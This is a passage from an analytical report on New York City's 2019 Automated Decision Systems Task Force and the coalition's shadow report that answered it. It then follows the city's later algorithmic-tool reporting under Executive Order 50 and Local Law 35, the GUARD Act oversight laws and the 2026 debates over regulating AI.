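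The Task Force found that the communities it most wanted to reach had more pressing concerns than ADS, and discussions went best when they dealt with policies close to people's lives. The Brooklyn tenants, for example, came to talk about face recognition at their own front door. This supports the coalition's argument for discussing real systems with the public, though the city was slow to show the Task Force any.

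### Reactions to the two reports

Members disagreed about what they had achieved. In April, Stoyanovich had said there was no point in having a task force if the city provided no examples. After the report came out, she told PoliticsNY that it represented "significant progress" and praised its emphasis on public education. She said the city could have given members access earlier, but that their role was to advise and the city would decide how to respond.

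Whittaker was much harsher. She told WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* (2019) that nobody had needed to convene a task force to write that report, and that the office it proposed would have very little authority. Greyerbiehl of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project came to a similar conclusion a few months later. They were mostly right. The passages on hearings and other city procedures probably draw partly on the briefings members received, but no recommendation cites anything the members learned from the four systems.

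Whittaker also rejected the idea that a broad definition had been an obstacle. In MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, she argued that a system's context and purpose should determine whether it counts, so even a spreadsheet could qualify. This test would cover a spreadsheet used to decide who gets benefits, but not every sum a clerk adds up. Someone would still have to judge each tool's purpose, which is close to what the city wanted its ranking to do.

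City Hall defended the report mainly by citing the level of agreement, telling PoliticsNY that 19 of the 20 members and chairs had reached consensus on the recommendations. The quoted statement did not name the twentieth person. City Hall also pointed to the new Algorithms Management and Policy Officer as proof that the report had made an impact. Because the members had chosen general wording to reach agreement, it is hard to tell from the figure how many of them wanted stronger measures. Whittaker complained that the report left out many dissenting views. Its chapter on challenges describes several disagreements but doesn't name the members on each side or set out their alternative proposals.

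Richardson called the city's report "a disappointment" in her interview with PoliticsNY and described her own as a last resort after months of failed attempts to work with the Task Force. She told CityLab that the new post was just an effort to make the city look as if it had done something. She feared that other governments would conclude they did not need to do anything either. But she also told PoliticsNY she was hopeful, because some people inside government had been pushing for change too.

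Much of the press sided with the critics. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) called the city's report "toothless" and complained that the recommendations started two-thirds of the way through, though they start about halfway. PoliticsNY correctly described the shadow report as bolder and more specific, but exaggerated when it wrote that the city's report made no mention of how agencies should act. Reporters examined the coalition's account less closely, and none of these articles noted that the two reports gave different numbers of systems. City Hall defended the Task Force in the articles but did not discuss the merits of the coalition's proposals.

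Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told CityLab that the Task Force's failure to learn which tools the city used was "very problematic", because such tools contain significant policy choices. She and her colleague Kenneth Bamberger wanted governments to treat buying an algorithm as policymaking instead of ordinary procurement. New York was not unusual in lacking an inventory. Nextgov reported that Portland, Oregon, had not made one either. Regular publication was at least possible, since Seattle updated a list of surveillance technologies every quarter and included some other city systems.

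The argument over definitions continued after the Task Force had dissolved. Richardson (2022), in *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems*, warned that poor definitions allow harmful systems to escape scrutiny, and proposed two of her own for laws and regulations. One opens by covering any "tool, software, system, process, function, program, method, model, and/or formula", as quoted in *What's in a Name*, a survey by the privacy advocacy group EPIC. It would be hard to exclude spreadsheets from that list. But Richardson also discussed how policymakers should decide on exemptions, using email filters and accounting software as test cases. She thus gave more attention to the city's concern about everyday office software than the shadow report had, since its only example was short-lived Excel formulas.

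EPIC defended broad definitions, arguing that a simple system can be as harmful or inaccurate as a complex one. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gave state lawmakers advice closer to the city's position. In *Automated Decision-Making Systems*, it urged them to define the particular systems that concerned them and to give agencies time to build the capacity to comply. Lawmakers could follow that advice and still impose binding duties, which the city's report did not propose.

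## What New York did after 2019, and which side it bears out

### Whether the city could list its systems

In April 2019 Jeff Thamkittikasem told the Council that the city did not plan to produce a list of its automated decision systems, but less than two years later he published one. Executive Order 50, which de Blasio signed on the day the city's report came out, required the new Algorithms Management and Policy Officer, a post Thamkittikasem held in an acting capacity, to collect information about agencies' "algorithmic tools" and put it online. His team began the process in September 2020 and spent four months on it, according to his *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting*. The directory's summary covers 44 agencies, nine of which reported a total of 16 tools.

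The officer followed the city's plan of starting with the most important tools. A tool counted only if it used complex data analysis, supported an agency's decisions and had a material effect on the public. Of these, agencies reported only those that used artificial intelligence or machine learning, or that handled information identifying individuals. These limits helped the city finish the list quickly, which supports its case for working in phases. But the Task Force had 18 months, so the city could probably have given its members a similar list.

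Mayor Eric Adams's Executive Order 3 of 2022 moved the work to a new Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI). The city cut the officer's post the same year, according to City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025). The annual list continued, and by then the Council had made it compulsory. New York City Council's *Local Law 35 of 2022* (2022) requires every agency to report each algorithmic tool it used at least once in the previous calendar year. A mayor can withdraw an executive order but cannot single-handedly repeal a law, which is a good argument for the coalition's preference for binding rules.

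The lists for 2020 and 2021 followed the rules under Executive Order 50, and the later ones follow Local Law 35. The figures since 2022 come from the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (March 2026).

| Year covered | Agencies reporting at least one tool | Tools reported |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 9 | 16 |
| 2021 | 11 | 21 |
| 2022 | 11 | 31 |
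| 2023 | 14 | 46 |
| 2024 | 13 | 55 |
| 2025 | 19 | 86 |

The number of tools has grown more than fivefold, but new software accounts for only part of that growth. After 2021, agencies had to report every qualifying tool, not just the high-priority ones. More agencies also took part, with 58 doing so for 2025. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025) also clarified that a tool affects the public if it creates or edits information for them. That year the Commission on Racial Equity reported Adobe Express, which it used to make images for social media.

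Agencies reported some old tools late. The Department of Investigation, which looks into fraud and other misconduct, reported nothing for 2020. A year later, in the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools*, it reported face recognition software it had used since March 2019. The software analyzes images of people, so it should have been a high priority from the start, and the entry gives no reason for the omission. The health department has used ChoiceMaker since 2003 to find duplicate immunization records, but for 2020 it reported only a program that searches Yelp and Twitter for complaints of food poisoning.

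In October 2024 OTI told the Council that it had asked 24 more offices to take part, including the Council itself, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024). At least one of those offices, the Council, is still missing from the 2025 list of 58 agencies.

### The definition, and agencies that report nothing

The Task Force never agreed on a definition, but the Council wrote a narrow one into Local Law 35. It covers only tools that come from machine learning, artificial intelligence, predictive analytics or similar data analysis, and that help with decisions about policies that materially affect the public. It excludes tools such as calculators, spell-checkers and spreadsheets. The city had argued in 2019 that a definition covering such things was unworkable, and the Council ended up closer to the city's position than to the coalition's. As a result,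 an agency could wrongly cut someone's benefits using a simple spreadsheet that never appears on the list.

Local Law 35 does not include the coalition's safeguard, a public record of exclusions. For 2025, 39 of the 58 agencies reported no tools, among them the departments of buildings, finance and housing preservation. Many of these reports are probably correct, since a small body such as the Civil Service Commission may have no use for predictive software, but readers cannot tell which ones are.

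OTI does not settle the matter either. At the October 2024 hearing, Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the Council's technology committee, asked about buildings and education department tools that were in a comptroller's report but not in OTI's. She probably meant the State Comptroller's 2023 audit. *Artificial Intelligence Governance* concluded that the city had no effective framework for governing AI. Alex Foard of OTI replied that his office gives agencies guidance but that they are always responsible for reporting their tools, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024). The Department of Buildings reported no tools for 2024 or 2025.

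The 2020 and 2021 lists had separate columns for the tools an agency identified and the tools it reported, whereas the 2024 and 2025 lists show only the tools reported. The loss is small, because the two columns matched for every agency in both 2020 and 2021. The match is a little suspicious, though, since agencies could identify a low-priority tool and leave it out of the directory, yet none recorded doing so.

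### What the public can learn from an entry

Under Local Law 35, an agency must report a tool's name, purpose and start date, the type and source of its data, how the agency uses the results, and any vendor's role. The agency does not have to publish the technical records the coalition had asked for, such as source code and test results, or tell people how to challenge a result.

A tool used by the Administration for Children's Services shows how useful the published information is. The tool estimates how likely it is that investigators will substantiate an allegation of physical or sexual abuse of a child within the next 24 months. The agency carries out about 50,000 investigations a year and has enough staff to double-check about 3,000, so it picks the investigations with the highest estimates. Neither the reviewers nor the original investigators see the estimates. A parent can learn from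 the published information that the agency does not use the tool to decide whether to remove a child, a use that worried the coalition.

A comparison of two years' lists shows that in 2024 the agency was still choosing cases with a version of the model trained on investigations from April 2014 to April 2016. Those investigations were at least eight years old by 2025, when the agency retrained the model on cases from 2012 to 2022, partly because policies and practices had changed.

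The entry does not give the model's error rate, compare its results for different racial groups, or list its variables. It mentions only administrative data about families' involvement with child welfare. City & State reported that a risk tool at the agency uses neighborhood and family size, which are correlated with socioeconomic status, but a reader cannot tell from the entry whether this model includes them. Test records of the kind the coalition requested would be much more useful here than more description.

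For some systems, though, a good description is enough to explain the method. According to Thamkittikasem's directory, each student in the school matching system "proposes" to a first-choice school, which holds places provisionally and may give them to applicants it ranks higher. Rejected students then try their next choice. A parent can follow this without seeing any code, which supports the city's decision not to ask agencies for it. But the description would not have helped the 144 students who received false rejections in 2019, because they needed to know that their own cases had gone wrong.

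Agencies must withhold information if disclosing it would break another law, endanger public safety or interfere with an active investigation. The coalition had wanted agencies to account for anything they withheld, but Local Law 35 does not require it. Unlike Local Law 49, it has no separate exemption for proprietary information, but vendors' secrecy still limits the list. The entry for Adobe Express describes the training data only as proprietary.

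Agencies also do not have to report what they pay for a tool or the terms of the contract, as citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on Local Law 35 reporting timeline and requirements* (2024) notes. The list therefore does not help with the full accounting of costs that the coalition had wanted.

OTI has gone beyond the legal minimum in other ways. It publishes the list as open data, and in the summer of 2025 it held four public sessions in Queens libraries, with 10 to 30 people at each. It then asked agencies for more detail about data and vendors, and added questions about how autonomous each tool is and how often staff use it. The coalition had argued for discussing real systems with the public, and these sessions are modest evidence that it was right.

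### Power over agencies

OTI manages the list but has no authority over the agencies that contribute to it. At a Council hearing in early 2026, covered in StateScoop's *NYC oversight hearing exposes gaps in agencies’ use of AI, surveillance tools*, Foard said each agency decides for itself whether a technology meets the law's criteria. OTI could not force an agency to report a tool or change one. It also had no complete list of the agencies that collect biometric data, such as the images used in face recognition. Carmen De La Rosa, the technology committee's new chair, said the Council's two previous requests for information had gone unanswered. Task Force members had much the same problem seven years earlier. This is the best evidence for the coalition's argument that an oversight body needs a legal right to information.

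The city's AI Action Plan of 2023 did not change this. The plan set 37 goals, and OTI told City & State that it had "addressed" 35 of them, though it was unclear how many it had completed. OTI's work included a panel of experts, preliminary guidance and public listening sessions. But the New York City Council complained in *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025) that agencies did not have to follow the guidance.

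The Council responded with the GUARD Act, a package of three bills that it passed on 25 November 2025. They are now Local Laws 188, 193 and 195, as listed in intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025*. Local Law 188 creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the risks of tools before agencies deploy them, take complaints from the public and carry out "corrective action". It passed 48 to 0, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), which also describes the office's duties. Local Law 193 sets basic standards for agencies' use of AI, including fairness testing and independent evaluation. Local Law 195 requires a public list of the AI systems that the office has assessed.

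These laws are much closer to the coalition's proposals than to the advisory office that the Task Force recommended. OTI argued against the main bill in October 2024. citymeetings.nyc's *Feedback on Introduction 199 office of algorithmic data integrity* (2024) records OTI's warning that the new office might undo OTI's work on risk assessment and take over some duties of the Commission on Human Rights. By early 2026, OTI was citing its work with the Council on the package as an achievement.

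The Council left a lot for the new office to decide. Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project objected before the vote that the bills did not specify standards for using AI or criteria for audits. John Paul Farmer, chief technology officer under de Blasio, wanted to know whether City Hall would give the office real influence and whether its reviews would be fast enough for agencies. Gutiérrez said the office would need a full staff. When OTI published the 2025 list in March 2026, it was still managing the reporting itself, and its overview did not mention the new office. The laws show that the Council wanted stronger oversight, but they are not yet evidence that it works.

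The police have additional obligations under the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020, which requires the department to publish policies on its surveillance technologies. The New York City Council added three related laws in 2025. Local Law 54 concerns the Department of Investigation's oversight of police surveillance, *Local Law 55 of 2025* (2025) requires a face recognition policy with regular audits, and Local Law 56 concerns the police department's transparency about its surveillance.

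The number of tools an agency reports is a poor guide to how much its software affects people's lives. Under Local Law 35, the police reported three tools for 2025, while the health department reported 17. The health department's entries for 2024 included several programs for analyzing genetic sequences, one of which helps track COVID-19 variants in wastewater.

### Explanations, complaints and lawsuits

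Local Law 35 still gives people affected by a listed tool no right to an explanation. The Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to take questions and complaints, but the summary of its duties includes no deadline for a reply and no right to sue. The coalition had wanted both. Complaining is also hard in practice because the annual list shows that an agency uses a tool, but not whether it used the tool on a particular applicant.

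New York has imposed stricter duties on private employers, with poor results so far. Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish it and notify candidates. Violations carry civil penalties. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because some may not have used a tool it covers.

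The State Comptroller's December 2025 audit was more damaging for the city. It called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Hoodline, a local news site, reported that the city's consumer and worker protection department had received only two complaints, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the companies they examined. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

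Two complaints in two years suggest that few candidates knew they had anything to complain about. The coalition's rules for agencies could fail in the same way if enforcement depended on complaints. This makes the city's insistence in 2019 on staff, money and training look more reasonable, but it doesn't justify going without binding rules.

In 2026 much of the debate shifted to AI companies and other businesses. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), published on 15 September by the New York City Public Advocate, the city's elected watchdog, called for better governance of AI. Ten days later, *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) reported on new Council bills and an upcoming hearing to which the Council had called Sam Altman of OpenAI and other executives. The hearing took place on 5 October.

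The U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed the package. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) listed ten bills and argued that their broad definitions could cover routine software, much as the Task Force had worried about spreadsheets. The Chamber also objected to private lawsuits and to rules whose standards the city had not yet written. The bills were still proposals when the Chamber submitted this testimony in late October.

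The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how the city's own tools affect city employees. The results are due three months after the study ends, but the law sets no deadline for completing the study.

### The shadow report's influence

On 26 November 2019, eight days before the shadow report appeared, Council Member Peter Koo introduced the bill that became Local Law 35, so the report cannot have prompted it. BetaNYC (2021), a civic technology group, links to its 27 November post announcing the bill. The report could still have affected the final version, because the Council considered the bill alongside the Task Force's record in January 2020 and did not pass an amended text until December 2021.

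Neither the text of Local Law 35 nor the Council's announcement of the GUARD Act credits the shadow report. City & State's history of the city's attempts at regulation covers the Task Force, the algorithms officer and the reporting law, but not the coalition's report. The similarities between the coalition's proposals and the later laws are weak evidence of influence, since the autumn 2017 draft of Vacca's bill already included a public list of systems. Coalition members also had other ways to influence the Council. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, for example, was still testifying on these questions in October 2025. Any effect the coalition had may owe more to years of such work than to the report.
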